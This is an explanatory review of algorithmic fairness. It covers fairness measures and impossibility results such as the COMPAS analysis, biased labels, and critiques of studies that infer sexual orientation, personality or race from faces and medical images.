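The error rates are identical, but the selection rates differ. Half of those selected from group B would drop out, compared with a fifth of those selected from group A. Group B has more people who would not complete the course, so the same 20% false positive rate produces more false positives.

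### The measures as formulas

In the formulas below, Y = 1 means that a person is a positive, and Ŷ = 1 means that the model selects them. G stands for the person's group, X for their features and R for the model's score, which estimates the probability that Y = 1.

- Demographic parity: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = B). Does the model select the same share of each group?
- Conditional parity: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | L = l, G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | L = l, G = B) for every value l of a relevant factor L. Among people who are alike in that factor, does the model select the same share of each group?
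- Equal opportunity: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B). Do positives have the same chance of selection in both groups?
- Equalised odds: equal opportunity, plus Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B). Do negatives also have the same chance?
- Predictive parity: Pr(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = Pr(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B). Is the model's selection equally likely to be right in both groups?
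- Calibration within groups: Pr(Y = 1 | R = r, G = A) = Pr(Y = 1 | R = r, G = B) = r for every score r. Of the people with a score of 0.7, are 70% positives in each group?
- Individual fairness: D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′). Do similar people get similar treatment? Here M(x) is the set of chances that the model gives a person with features x, D is the distance between two such sets, and d is how much two people differ in ways that matter for the task.
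- Counterfactual fairness: Pr(Ŷ(G←A) = 1 | X = x, G = A) = Pr(Ŷ(G←B) = 1 | X = x, G = A), where Ŷ(G←B) is the decision that the person would have received as a member of B. Would this applicant have fared the same in the other group?

The training model satisfies equalised odds, and so equal opportunity, but neither demographic parity nor predictive parity. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalised odds and equal opportunity because they found two faults in demographic parity. First, a firm can satisfy it by selecting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other. This may happen unintentionally when the firm has little data on one of the groups. Second, demographic parity rules out a perfect model whenever base rates differ, as they do in the training example, where a perfect model would select 500 people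 from A and 200 from B.

Individual fairness needs no group labels, but somebody has to define d, the measure of how different two people are, and Hardt and colleagues point out that a suitable definition can be hard to find. Counterfactual fairness needs a causal graph. Changing "male" to "female" in a file is not enough, because everything that group membership influences has to change as well.

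### What the impossibility results prove

The best-known conflict between fairness measures concerns COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black people high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be correct for both groups. Chouldechova (2017) confirmed both findings in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, using records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and showed that one followed from the other.

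The proof is short. A group of N people has FPR × (1 − p) × N false positives and (1 − FNR) × p × N true positives. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of false to true positives is also (1 − PPV)/PPV. Combining the two gives:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. If the firm wanted a PPV of 80% in both groups while still selecting 80% of the positives, the false positive rate would have to be 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% in group B, against 20% in group A. In the Broward data the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

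When base rates differ between two groups, a model with the same PPV in both, strictly between 0 and 1, cannot also satisfy equalised odds. An imperfect model can still achieve both equal PPV and equalised odds if its PPV is 100%. For example, a model that selects 80% of the positives in each group and no negatives has a PPV of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in both groups, although it misses the other 20% of positives.

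Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about scores. They considered three conditions: calibration within groups, the same average score for positives in both groups, and the same average score for negatives in both groups. All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the features predict every outcome with certainty. To see why, call the positives' average score x and the negatives' average y. Calibration makes a group's overall average equal to its base rate, so px + (1 − p)y = p, or

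y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x)

With a base rate of 50%, y = 1 − x. With a base rate of 20%, y = 0.25(1 − x). Both equations hold at the same time only when x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. The argument does not depend on where the scores come from, so it applies equally to a judge's estimates. When base rates are equal, a model can meet all three conditions, but it does not necessarily do so.

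Demographic parity also conflicts with other fairness measures when base rates differ. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) shows that, in this case, a score with the same distribution in both groups cannot be calibrated within each, and that if it also satisfies equalised odds, it carries no information about the outcome.

### Improving on several measures at once

The theorems rule out only certain combinations of perfect scores, so a gain on one measure need not worsen another. Suppose an earlier version of the training model had identified only half of the 200 people in B who would complete the course. It selected 26% of B, and 38% of those selected would complete the course. Raising B's true positive rate to 80% increases those figures to 32% and 50%, bringing both closer to group A's. It also closes the gap in true positive rates and leaves the false positive rates equal.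 Nobody in A loses a place if the firm can add 60 for the extra people selected from B.

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derive an equation that describes the trade-off more precisely. It applies to scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole and to outcomes with two values:

imbalance + miscalibration = MSE × [Pr(G = A | Y = 1) − Pr(G = A | Y = 0)]

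Imbalance is a weighted average of the difference in score between groups among people with the same true outcome. Miscalibration is a weighted average of the difference in outcome between groups among people with the same score. Mean squared error, the average squared gap between score and outcome, measures accuracy. If accuracy stays the same, reducing either imbalance or miscalibration increases the other, but better accuracy reduces total unfairness.

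For the training model, the right-hand side is 0.15 × 0.33, or about 0.050. All of it is miscalibration, because the error rates are equal. A better model, with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups, lowers the total to 0.029 and raises the PPVs to 90% and 69%. However, the gap between the selection rates widens, because a more accurate model's selection rates are closer to the base rates. The first group's rate stays at 50%, while the second's falls from 32% to 26%. The total is a net figure, so it can be small because opposite violations cancel out.

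Elzayn and Goldin tested standard software for making models fairer on the COMPAS data and three other datasets. On COMPAS, methods that reduced one fairness violation tended to increase another, and their loss of accuracy increased the total. The pessimistic reading is therefore closer to the truth for adjustments that add no new information. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) notes that other researchers have improved accuracy and fairness together by collecting more data or by accounting for bias in the data they had. More data helps less if its labels are biased. Ceccon and colleagues switched a fifth of the disadvantaged group's favourable training labels to unfavourable. In six of eight comparisons, leaving the group out of the training data then gave a slightly smaller gap in true positive rates than including it, though most of the differences were within the noise.

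Few organisations insist on exact equality. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed the groups' false positive rates, false negative rates and PPVs to differ by up to five percentage points. When base rates were less than 20 points apart, many combinations of rates were possible within that tolerance. This is consistent with the approximate version of Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, in which the conflict becomes strict only as the tolerance approaches zero.

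Bell and colleagues then searched real datasets for selections of people that roughly met all three measures. For employment in New York, with groups defined by race, they found one for every number of places they tried. For a Ukrainian-language exam, with base rates of 4% for female students and 11% for male students, they found none. Their search used the true outcomes, so finding a suitable selection doesn't prove that a model could produce it from the features. In *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022) adjusted working models and improved demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity at the same time, with little loss of performance.

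### Who bears each error

The choice of a fairness measure starts with how the decision affects people. When the decision offers a benefit, such as a training place, the person wronged is usually someone who would have completed the course but was refused a place. This error is a false negative, and equal opportunity compares its rate across groups. When the decision imposes a punishment, the people harmed are those wrongly classed as high-risk, who are false positives. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives a long sentence to defendants classed as high-risk and a short one to everyone else. Among people who do not reoffend, the gap between the groups' average sentences equals the difference between the two sentences multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the same score decided who received support services, a false positive would give help to someone who did not need it.

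The training table can also describe a fraud model if "selects" is read as "investigates". An innocent person has a 20% chance of being investigated in either group, so the false positive rates are equal. But half of the people investigated in B are innocent, compared with a fifth in A, so the false discovery rates differ. The false positive rate matters more to someone asking how likely innocent people are to be investigated, and the false discovery rate matters more to someone asking whether an investigation is justified. Amsterdam faced this kind of choice with its welfare fraud model.

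*Fairness vs Performance* (2026) points out that the classical fairness measures assume a favourable decision is worth the same to positives and negatives. This is not true of loans, because a borrower who cannot repay may end up worse off than before. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) describes an argument, based on John Rawls's theory of justice, for choosing the measure that best tracks the finances of the worst-off group. Simulations suggest that loans that applicants cannot repay hurt their finances far more than any other outcome, so the argument favours comparing how those loans are distributed across groups.

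Another approach is to assign a value to each cell of the confusion matrix. If completing the course is worth +1 to an applicant, dropping out −1 and rejection 0, the training model's average benefit is 0.3 for group A and 0 for group B, even though equalised odds holds. These values are open to dispute, but *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) argues that standard group measures also contain such value judgements, usually hidden in technical details.

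Laypeople may choose different fairness measures than specialists do. In *I think this is fair* (2025), 26 participants matched measures to features in a credit decision. None chose demographic parity, which AI experts often use, and only six kept the same measure for every feature. The study is small and covers only credit, but it suggests that asking the people affected could change which measures are chosen.

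### When the label is wrong

Every measure that uses Y depends on Y being recorded accurately. Suppose 500 people in group B would actually complete the course, the same number as in group A, but supervisors unfairly failed 300 people like them in the past. The recorded base rate for B is then 20%, and an audit produces exactly the table above, with a true positive rate of 80% in both groups.

If the model selects the 300 mislabelled people at the same rate as others recorded as negatives, it picks 60 of them, for a total of 160 + 60 = 220 of the 500 people in group B who would complete the course. The real true positive rate in B is then 44%, against 80% in group A. Equalised odds does not reveal this gap. Demographic parity does show a disparity, because it compares selection rates (50% in A and 32% in B) without using the labels.

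*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports that Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data to equalise the base rates. Traditional measures then appeared to show parity, but data from audit studies, which typically compare matched applications from different groups, still showed a disparity of about 10%. The COMPAS data also have a label problem, because they record who was caught rather than who reoffended. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police are more likely to catch reoffenders from one group, the error rates are misleading.

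A biased label also makes fairness seem to reduce accuracy more than it does. A model that corrects for past prejudice will look inaccurate if the test data contain the same prejudice. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) describes earlier work in which fairness and accuracy rose together when the test data were given simulated fair labels.

Ceccon and colleagues recommend demographic parity where trustworthy labels are scarce and the outcome is desirable, as in employment and credit. They recommend equal opportunity where labels are reasonably accurate and missed cases do the most harm, as in medicine. Demographic parity does not reveal the true base rates, so someone still has to judge whether a gap in the records reflects a real difference or past unfairness.

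### Whether the trait bears on the outcome

A gap in selection rates may come from something that matters for the job. Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and 400 people in A and 200 in B hold a licence that the work requires. A model that selects half of the licence holders in each group, and no one else, selects 20% of A and 10% of B. It fails demographic parity but satisfies conditional parity with the licence as the relevant factor.

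The result of a conditional parity test depends on which factors the auditor holds constant. In the studio-portrait example, an auditor who compared only applicants with the same kind of picture would find perfect conditional parity, because that comparison removes the difference that causes the gap. An auditor should hold a factor constant only if it bears on the outcome, and even then should ask whether past discrimination shaped it.

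An auditor can also add conditions to the other group measures. Chouldechova found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Adjusting for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge reduced this to 1.7, so those factors accounted for only part of the gap.

An irrelevant attribute can also affect decisions without creating any gap between recorded groups. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for places, and raters would consider 300 of each attractive. A model that favours attractive faces selects 60% of the attractive applicants and 20% of the others, so it takes 180 + 140 = 320 men and 320 women. Demographic parity holds exactly between the sexes, yet attractive applicants are three times as likely to be selected. No fairness measure that compares men with women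 will reveal this.

To detect discrimination based on attractiveness, someone has to suspect it and then either have people rate the photographs or make counterfactual edits to them. Organisations have little legal reason to look, because most anti-discrimination statutes cover only protected characteristics, which usually don't include attractiveness. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) warns in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* that AI systems can sort people into new classes that match no protected characteristic and so escape these laws, even when the sorting is unfair.

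### Objections to group measures

Philosophers disagree about which group measures, if any, capture fairness. Hedden argues that calibration within groups is the only one that fairness requires, because a given score should be equally strong evidence about everyone who receives it. Hu (2025) replies that a score calibrated for men and women will be miscalibrated for some other grouping of the same people unless it predicts perfectly. Eva accepts that no realistic score is calibrated for every conceivable group, but thinks only socially significant groups are likely to concern us.

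Babic and Johnson King (2025) look instead at the ratio of false positives to false negatives. They treat a difference between groups as initial evidence that the decision-maker cares about them unequally. In the training example, the ratio is 1 for group A and 4 for group B, even though the error rates are the same. Hellman, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that covers this debate, considers an unequal ratio a reason to investigate rather than unfairness in itself, because the ratio also depends on base rates.

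More generally, equal numbers do not guarantee equal treatment. Hardt and colleagues proved that situations with different causes, and intuitively different degrees of fairness, can produce the same joint pattern of groups, predictions and outcomes. Any measure that uses only those three gives both situations the same result. Adding more measures does not fully solve the problem. Matsui Smola and Smola proved that if the groups' features differ at all, a model can pass any finite list of criteria and still fail another, even with equal base rates. Under their theorem, any difference between the groups is a potential violation, including differences nobody would object to. The theorem therefore shows that a checklist cannot certify fairness, but it does not show that a model which passes one does harm.

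A model can select groups at equal rates while treating them differently. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a model that favours a group through one feature and penalizes it through another, so that the selection rates match. Ferrara's "Equal Treatment Inspector" checks for this by calculating how much each feature contributed to each decision, then training a classifier to predict the group from those contributions. If the classifier does better than chance, the model is treating the groups differently.

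Green and Hu argue more broadly that calling a conflict between statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". Lazar and Stone keep the statistics but tie them to social facts. For them, a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve that accuracy without unreasonably compromising predictions for others. Under that test, a gap in accuracy that comes from neglect can be unfair even if an unavoidable gap of the same size is not.

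### Can race or sex change on its own?

Counterfactual fairness requires knowing what an applicant would have been like as a member of another group. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that race and sex cannot be neatly separated from the rest of a person's life. Suppose a model learns that people with mathematics degrees make good programmers. Society steers men towards mathematics and women away from it, and they consider this part of what it is to be a man or a woman. If so, changing an applicant's sex while keeping the degree would change only part of the applicant's sex, and a model that uses the degree would be using sex even without a column for it.

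Weinberger replies that a causal analysis can focus on the signals of race or sex, such as a name on an application, which employers react to and experimenters can change. Beigang proposes matching people from different groups who are alike in every other respect, then checking predictive parity and equalised odds among the matched pairs. But if income is part of what constitutes race, matching people on income removes some of the difference the comparison is meant to examine.

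The strong form of the objection implies that no measure based on a group label can assess fairness between real social groups. A weaker form requires only that people who use such measures state and defend their view of what race or sex is. An auditor can meet the weaker demand by publishing the causal graph. A model that relies on mathematics degrees may fail counterfactual fairness if the graph has an arrow from sex to degree subject, but may pass if it doesn't. The auditor cannot determine from records of the model's decisions which graph is right.

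## Studies that predict personal traits from faces

Researchers have trained models to predict sexual orientation, politics, criminal convictions and personality from photographs of faces. These studies measure how well a photograph predicts a trait, but accuracy alone does not show why. The information could come from the shape of the face, a pair of glasses, or how other people treat somebody who looks like that.

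### From a face to a prediction

Many of these studies first use a neural network to turn each photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Developers usually train this network for facial recognition, so it should produce similar embeddings for pictures of the same person and dissimilar ones for pictures of different people. The researchers then take photographs of people whose trait they know, fit a second model to predict the trait from the embeddings, and test it on photographs they held back.

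Trait labels can come from the people photographed or from strangers' impressions of them. These impressions can have consequences even when they are wrong. *First Impressions* (2018), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which quick judgements of candidates' competence based only on their faces predicted the outcomes of 72.4% of US Senate races. A model trained on such judgements learns the raters' impressions, including their prejudices.

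In *A Set of Distinct Facial Traits Learned by Machines Is Not Predictive of Appearance Bias in the Wild*, Steed and Caliskan (2021) trained a model to predict people's first impressions of traits such as competence, using embeddings from FaceNet, a widely used face-recognition model. Their model could predict impressions of artificial faces that psychologists had altered to bring out a trait, but not of randomly generated faces. Its competence scores for real politicians had no significant correlation with their vote shares. A model can therefore learn an exaggerated stereotype and still fail to reproduce how people judge ordinary faces.

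### Sexual orientation from dating photographs

In 2018, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski published the best-known study of this kind. They ran more than 35,000 photographs from a dating website through a facial-recognition network and trained a second model to tell gay people from straight people. Everyone in the sample was white and lived in the United States. Given one photograph each of a gay man and a straight man, the model picked out the gay man 81% of the time. The figure for women was 71%. With five photographs per person, the figures rose to 91% and 83%. Human judges did little better than chance.

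A model that scores 91% on pairs can still be wrong about most of the men it labels gay. *Author Note*, Kosinski and Wang's reply to their critics, gives the example of 1,000 men, of whom 70 are gay. Among the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 are gay and 53 are straight. The false positive rate is low, at 6% (53 of 930 straight men), but the false discovery rate is 53%. Choosing 100 men at random would find only about seven of the 70 gay men, so the model still reveals a good deal.

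Much of the dispute is about where the information comes from. Wang and Kosinski attributed much of it to fixed facial features. On average, the gay men's faces looked more feminine than the straight men's, and the lesbians' faces more masculine than the straight women's. Wang and Kosinski linked this to a theory that hormones before birth influence both the face and sexual orientation. In *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024) object that a classifier's accuracy cannot support a biological theory while other explanations remain open. They point to glasses, makeup and facial hair, and report that head tilt and camera angle gave the strongest signal. Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell also dispute the original interpretation in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* According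 to Privacy International's *Questions continue about study claiming that AI can infer sexual orientation*, the three researchers' reanalysis showed that answers to a handful of yes/no questions about how people present themselves predict orientation almost as well as the model.

Kosinski and Wang accept that grooming differs between gay and straight people. In their sample, lesbians tended to wear less eye makeup and straight men were more likely to wear baseball caps. But they argue that the shape of the face matters too, because the outline alone predicted sexual orientation with over 70% accuracy for men and over 60% for women. They also point out that their network had been trained to recognise the same person across pictures, so it should rely on features that stay the same.

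Neither argument rules out presentation as an explanation. Someone who always wears glasses or holds the camera high looks consistent across pictures for reasons unrelated to bone structure. The outline of a face also changes with the angle of the head. In the study, the average face of gay men had a larger forehead and a narrower jaw, which is roughly how a face looks when it tilts forward.

Kosinski and his co-authors later tried to control for grooming, expression and posture by standardising them in a 2024 study of political views. The model's predictions still correlated with participants' politics at 0.22. Andrews and colleagues suspect that head tilt again explains the result. The model relied mainly on the eyebrows, nostrils, lip corners and jaw edge, whose proportions change most when a head tips forward. The researchers told participants to hold their chins at a right angle to their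 bodies, but nothing held their heads in place. The explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require measuring the tilt in each photograph.

Kosinski and Wang report that two other teams have replicated the 2018 result with their own data. The model also did about as well on a separate set of Facebook pictures. These results strengthen the evidence that ordinary profile pictures can reveal sexual orientation, but they do not show why. In *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018) argue that such studies take a social phenomenon out of context. People on a dating site, for instance, choose pictures to attract particular partners.

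Whether the predictions rely on facial structure or on grooming matters less for privacy. Kosinski and Wang reply that even if all the information came from grooming and fashion, gay people would still be at risk, because many of those choices are unconscious and hard to change. They are right, because a hostile employer could misuse a proxy based on glasses and camera angles as easily as one based on jaw shape, at least until habits changed.

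### Personality scores for 96,000 MBA graduates

*AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues, 2025) estimated the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) from graduates' LinkedIn photographs. It then tested whether these estimates predicted school rank and pay.

The graduates' personality scores came from a model rather than a test. Kachur and colleagues built the model by training neural networks on volunteers' photographs and questionnaire answers, separately for men and women. The current version uses data from 128,453 people. In the original validation sample, photo scores correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.14 to 0.36, so the photograph accounted for at most 13% of the variation in any trait. Ratings by people who know the person, such as co-workers, correlate with self-ratings at 0.30 to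 0.41.

The researchers began with 235,930 people who had graduated from the top 110 US MBA programmes between 2000 and 2023. They kept those with a usable photograph and a first job in the United States, which left 70,593 men and 26,316 women. For each sex they fitted a regression of the form:

log(pay) = α + β₁ × openness + … + β₅ × neuroticism + controls

They used the five coefficients to calculate the pay that each person's photo scores alone would predict, and compared the average prediction for the top fifth of people with that for the bottom fifth. "Desirable" personalities are therefore simply those whose scores go with higher pay in these data. The gap in pay in the first job after the degree changed as the researchers added controls:

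| Controls, each row adding to the last | Gap for men | Gap for women |
|---|---|---|
| Graduation year | 8.4% | 11.8% |
| Race | 10.9% | 11.5% |
| Attractiveness and features of the picture | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| Age | 4.8% | 6.2% |
| Business school | 4.3% | 4.7% |

The picture controls include blur, glasses, facial expression, apparent age and the probability that the photograph was edited. For men, controlling for attractiveness and these picture features removed more than half of the gap, so much of what first looked like personality overlapped with them. The remaining gap may still reflect looks, because the attractiveness score is another model's estimate and employers may notice things it misses.

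As a benchmark, Guenzel and colleagues report that, among graduates and with the same controls, Black men earned 3.5% less than white men and Black women earned 7.3% less than white women. They also compare the pay gap between the top and bottom fifths of personality scores with the effect of one standard deviation of attractiveness, which goes with 1.4% higher pay for men and 0.7% for women. That comparison makes personality look stronger relative to attractiveness than it is, because the top and bottom fifths of a bell curve are, on average, about 2.8 standard deviations apart. Over that distance, the pay difference for attractiveness would be about 3.9% for men, close to the 4.3% for personality, and about 2% for women.

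Men in the top fifth attended programmes ranked 2.6 places higher than those attended by men in the bottom fifth, after controls for graduation year, race, age, attractiveness and the picture. For women, the difference was 6.6 places. These differences are 7.3% and 17.3% of the average rank. They are averages over large groups, so they are of little use for judging any one applicant. Without controls, the five scores together explain 0.1% of the variation in school rank among men and 1.2% among women.

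The scores also predicted pay growth over the first five years, with a gap of 2.2% for men and 2.4% for women. The top fifth, ranked here by the scores that go with longer tenure, stayed in their first firm 20% longer among men and 37% longer among women. The individual traits were less consistent. Conscientiousness went with faster pay growth for men but slower growth for women.

The photo scores might reflect academic ability, so the researchers obtained grades and admission-test scores from several leading MBA programmes. Most correlations with the photo scores were weak, and controlling for academic results hardly changed the pay gap, which was about 22% for men and 16% for women. These gaps may be overstated, because the regressions covered only 883 men and 217 women. The method combines the scores in whatever way best fits pay, so even random numbers would produce some gap, and a smaller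 sample would produce a larger one. None of the five scores was statistically significant for women.

The pay figures are also estimates. Revelio Labs, which supplied the data, bases them on job title, company, location, experience and seniority, without seeing anyone's contract. Two people with the same details get the same estimate even if one negotiated a higher salary or did much better work. The study therefore shows which jobs people got, and having a face that interviewers like could help someone get a job.

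The researchers do not recommend the method for hiring. They call it "statistical discrimination in its most fundamental form", because it judges people by features that are hard to change. In their view, race and sex may be the easier problem, since a developer can program a screening model to give demographic groups equal outcomes. They find it harder to justify rejecting one white man in favour of another because of his face. They also worry that people would have less reason to work on their personalities if the improvement did not show in a photograph.

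### The charge of physiognomy

Physiognomy is the practice of reading character from outward appearance. Its supporters used it to justify slavery and forced sterilisation, and it largely fell out of favour after the defeat of the Nazis. *Physiognomy in the Age of AI* places Wang and Kosinski's study in this tradition, and Gizmodo's *We're Doing AI Phrenology Again* makes a similar criticism of the MBA study. Andrews and colleagues wrote before the MBA study appeared, but they criticise the model that study depends on, which is by Kachur and colleagues.

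They do not deny that such models can be accurate. They argue that all natural data contain patterns and that researchers add more when they collect and label the data. Their example is a study by Wu and Zhang, whose model was about 90% accurate at distinguishing Chinese men with a criminal record from other men using identity photographs. In the few pictures that Wu and Zhang published, the men with a record wore black T-shirts and looked unhappy, while the others wore white collars and jackets and smiled, so a model could score well by recognising a collar. Clothes indicate income, and poorer people are more likely to be arrested and convicted.

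A similar worry applies to the personality scores, because Kachur and colleagues trained their model on volunteers' descriptions of themselves. People who rate themselves generously might also choose more flattering pictures, and a network could learn to recognise those pictures. Andrews and colleagues conclude that only direct biological evidence could show that a face and a character trait share a biological cause. That is a reasonable standard for a claim about biology, but the test for an employer's claim is whether the score predicts how well people do the job.

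Kosinski and Wang reply that physiognomists relied on superstition and racist theories, but that some of their claims could still be true by accident. They cite studies in which people judge strangers' traits from faces slightly better than chance. These studies support the claim that pictures carry some information about character, but they do not show how much of it comes from the face and how much from presentation.

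The MBA study offers some evidence that its scores capture personality. As in earlier questionnaire research, conscientiousness is associated with better academic results and extraversion with worse ones. The scores are also fairly stable between a person's LinkedIn picture and a school directory picture taken about eight years earlier, but scores for attractiveness or habitual expression might be stable too. Other results fit less well. Agreeableness predicts a better-ranked school for men and a worse-ranked one for women. The correlation between the conscientiousness and extraversion scores is 0.70 among men but 0.03 among women, a large difference that is hard to explain if the two networks measure the same traits.

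### Ability or employers' tastes

Even a perfectly accurate prediction of pay would not show that a face reveals ability. Suppose a school has 1,000 graduates and employers like the faces of 500 of them. Half of those 500 are able, and so are half of the rest. Employers pay able graduates $120,000 and the others $100,000, plus $5,000 for a face they like. Graduates whose faces employers like then earn $115,000 on average and the rest $110,000, a gap of 4.5%.

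A model trained on photographs and pay would learn this gap. Controlling for ability would not shrink it, because ability is unrelated to faces in this example. For the same reason, the fact that the MBA results changed little after controlling for grades is not evidence against employers' tastes as an explanation. If a firm used the model to hire the 500 highest scorers, it would get 250 able people, the same number it would expect from hiring 500 at random. The next model, trained on the firm's records, would learn the same bias.

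A later version of the study, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026), finds that people earn more when their photo scores match the demands of their occupation. This could be because outgoing people do better in jobs such as sales, or because employers pay more to people who look like their idea of a salesperson.

Better evidence would come from work, such as code or written reports, that assessors mark without knowing who produced it, so that looks can't influence the marks. If photo scores predicted those marks among people doing the same job, the case that the photo scores reflect ability would be much stronger. The MBA study's test scores come closest to such a measure, and they are only weakly related to the photo scores. But the tests measure reasoning more than personality, so the weak correlation does not show that the photo scores fail to reflect personality.

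Researchers could also compare employers who see applicants' faces before hiring with employers who do not. If faces predicted starting pay only when employers saw them, and the jobs and applicants were otherwise similar, this would suggest that the link reflects employers' tastes. Researchers can measure employers' reactions to faces more directly with experiments that change only the face in an application.

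Giving the graduates a personality questionnaire would also help show what the photo scores measure. If graduates with the same questionnaire results still differed in pay as their photo scores predicted, the scores would probably reflect something besides the personality traits they are named after, possibly looks. Errors in the questionnaire could produce the same result, though.

In a job that involves meeting customers, an attractive person may sell more because customers prefer attractive people. An employer who hires for those extra sales passes the customers' preference on. Looks may also shape personality itself. PsyPost's *Early physical attractiveness predicts a more socially effective personality in adulthood* describes a study in which twelve raters scored high-school yearbook photographs for attractiveness, and the scores predicted the students' personalities in their mid-thirties.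 If people are friendlier to attractive teenagers, those teenagers may grow up more sociable. A photograph could then reveal a real trait that exists partly because of how others reacted to the face. To test this, researchers would have to measure looks, personality and how others treat people repeatedly from childhood, because a single photograph and a later salary cannot show which came first.

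## Medical scans that reveal race, sex and age

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that neural networks can tell a patient's race from a chest X-ray, which radiologists widely assumed nobody could do. The researchers trained networks on chest X-rays from hospitals in Boston, Stanford and Atlanta to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. In a photograph of a face, by contrast, people can see much of what a model can detect.

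Researchers in this field usually measure a model's performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random case with the trait than to a random case without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The networks scored 0.97 to 0.99 for each racial group on new X-rays from the same source, and 0.91 to 0.98 on X-rays from a different source. Similar networks scored 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

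*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a model with three radiologists, each with over ten years' experience in chest imaging, who judged race, sex and age from 480 X-rays. The model's internal features contained more of this information than the radiologists could read from the images.

Gichoya and colleagues then tried to destroy the signal by degrading the X-rays:

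| Change to the X-ray | AUROC for race |
|---|---|
| Shrinking it to 160 × 160 pixels | Above 0.95 |
| Clipping the brightest pixels, to hide bone density | 0.95 to 0.96 (Black patients) |
| Adding noise | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Covering the regions that a saliency map highlights | 0.67 or more |
| Blurring | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| Shrinking it to 4 × 4 pixels | Still above chance |

One ninth of the image was usually almost as informative as the whole. The researchers also applied a high-pass filter, which removes broad shapes and keeps fine texture. The networks still performed well on images that the radiologists on the team could no longer recognise as X-rays.

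### Where the information comes from

The obvious explanations were weak predictors of race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses reached 0.61 at most. Age, sex, disease and build together reached only 0.65. Gichoya and colleagues could not identify any image feature that accounted for the result, though they accept that a combination of many might explain part of it.

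Later work looked at how hospitals take chest X-rays. Technicians can send the beam from front to back, which is common with portable machines, or from back to front. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), the front-to-back view made up 76% of White patients' X-rays, 69% of Black patients' and 66% of Hispanic patients'. The difference is small, and guessing from the view alone would separate Black from White patients with an AUROC of less than 0.54. A panel that examined the same models' cues also described anatomical ones, such as more conspicuous bones and a lower collarbone, and warned that social differences between the groups could explain these cues.

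*RadDiff* (2026), which compared X-rays of White and Asian patients, attributes race prediction largely to cues unrelated to biology, such as how the hospital took the image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports a similar finding for ultrasound videos of the heart. Models predicted age and sex well, but predicted race less accurately and generalized poorly to other institutions. No one has yet fully explained how models predict race from chest X-rays.

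### Encoding an attribute and using it

A model trained to find disease might use race as a shortcut, meaning a correlation that helps on the training data but has no clinical basis. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* had earlier given grounds for this concern by finding that classifiers wrongly called patients from under-served groups healthy more often than other patients.

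Many hospitals and companies now build diagnostic models on ready-made encoders, networks that turn an image into an embedding. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, tested how much three of these encoders reveal. They fitted a simple linear model to the embeddings of X-rays from 15,000 Stanford patients:

| Encoder | What it learned from | Race | Sex | Age group |
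|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | Biomedical images and text | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| DINOv2 | General images | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| RAD-DINO | Chest X-rays | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The AUROCs for race are lower than those of Gichoya and colleagues, probably because those researchers trained whole networks to identify race. Askari and Golnari also report each patient's "vulnerability", meaning how easily an attacker could work out that the patient's X-rays were in the training data. In the Stanford data, patients whose race, sex or age was easier to read were no more vulnerable.

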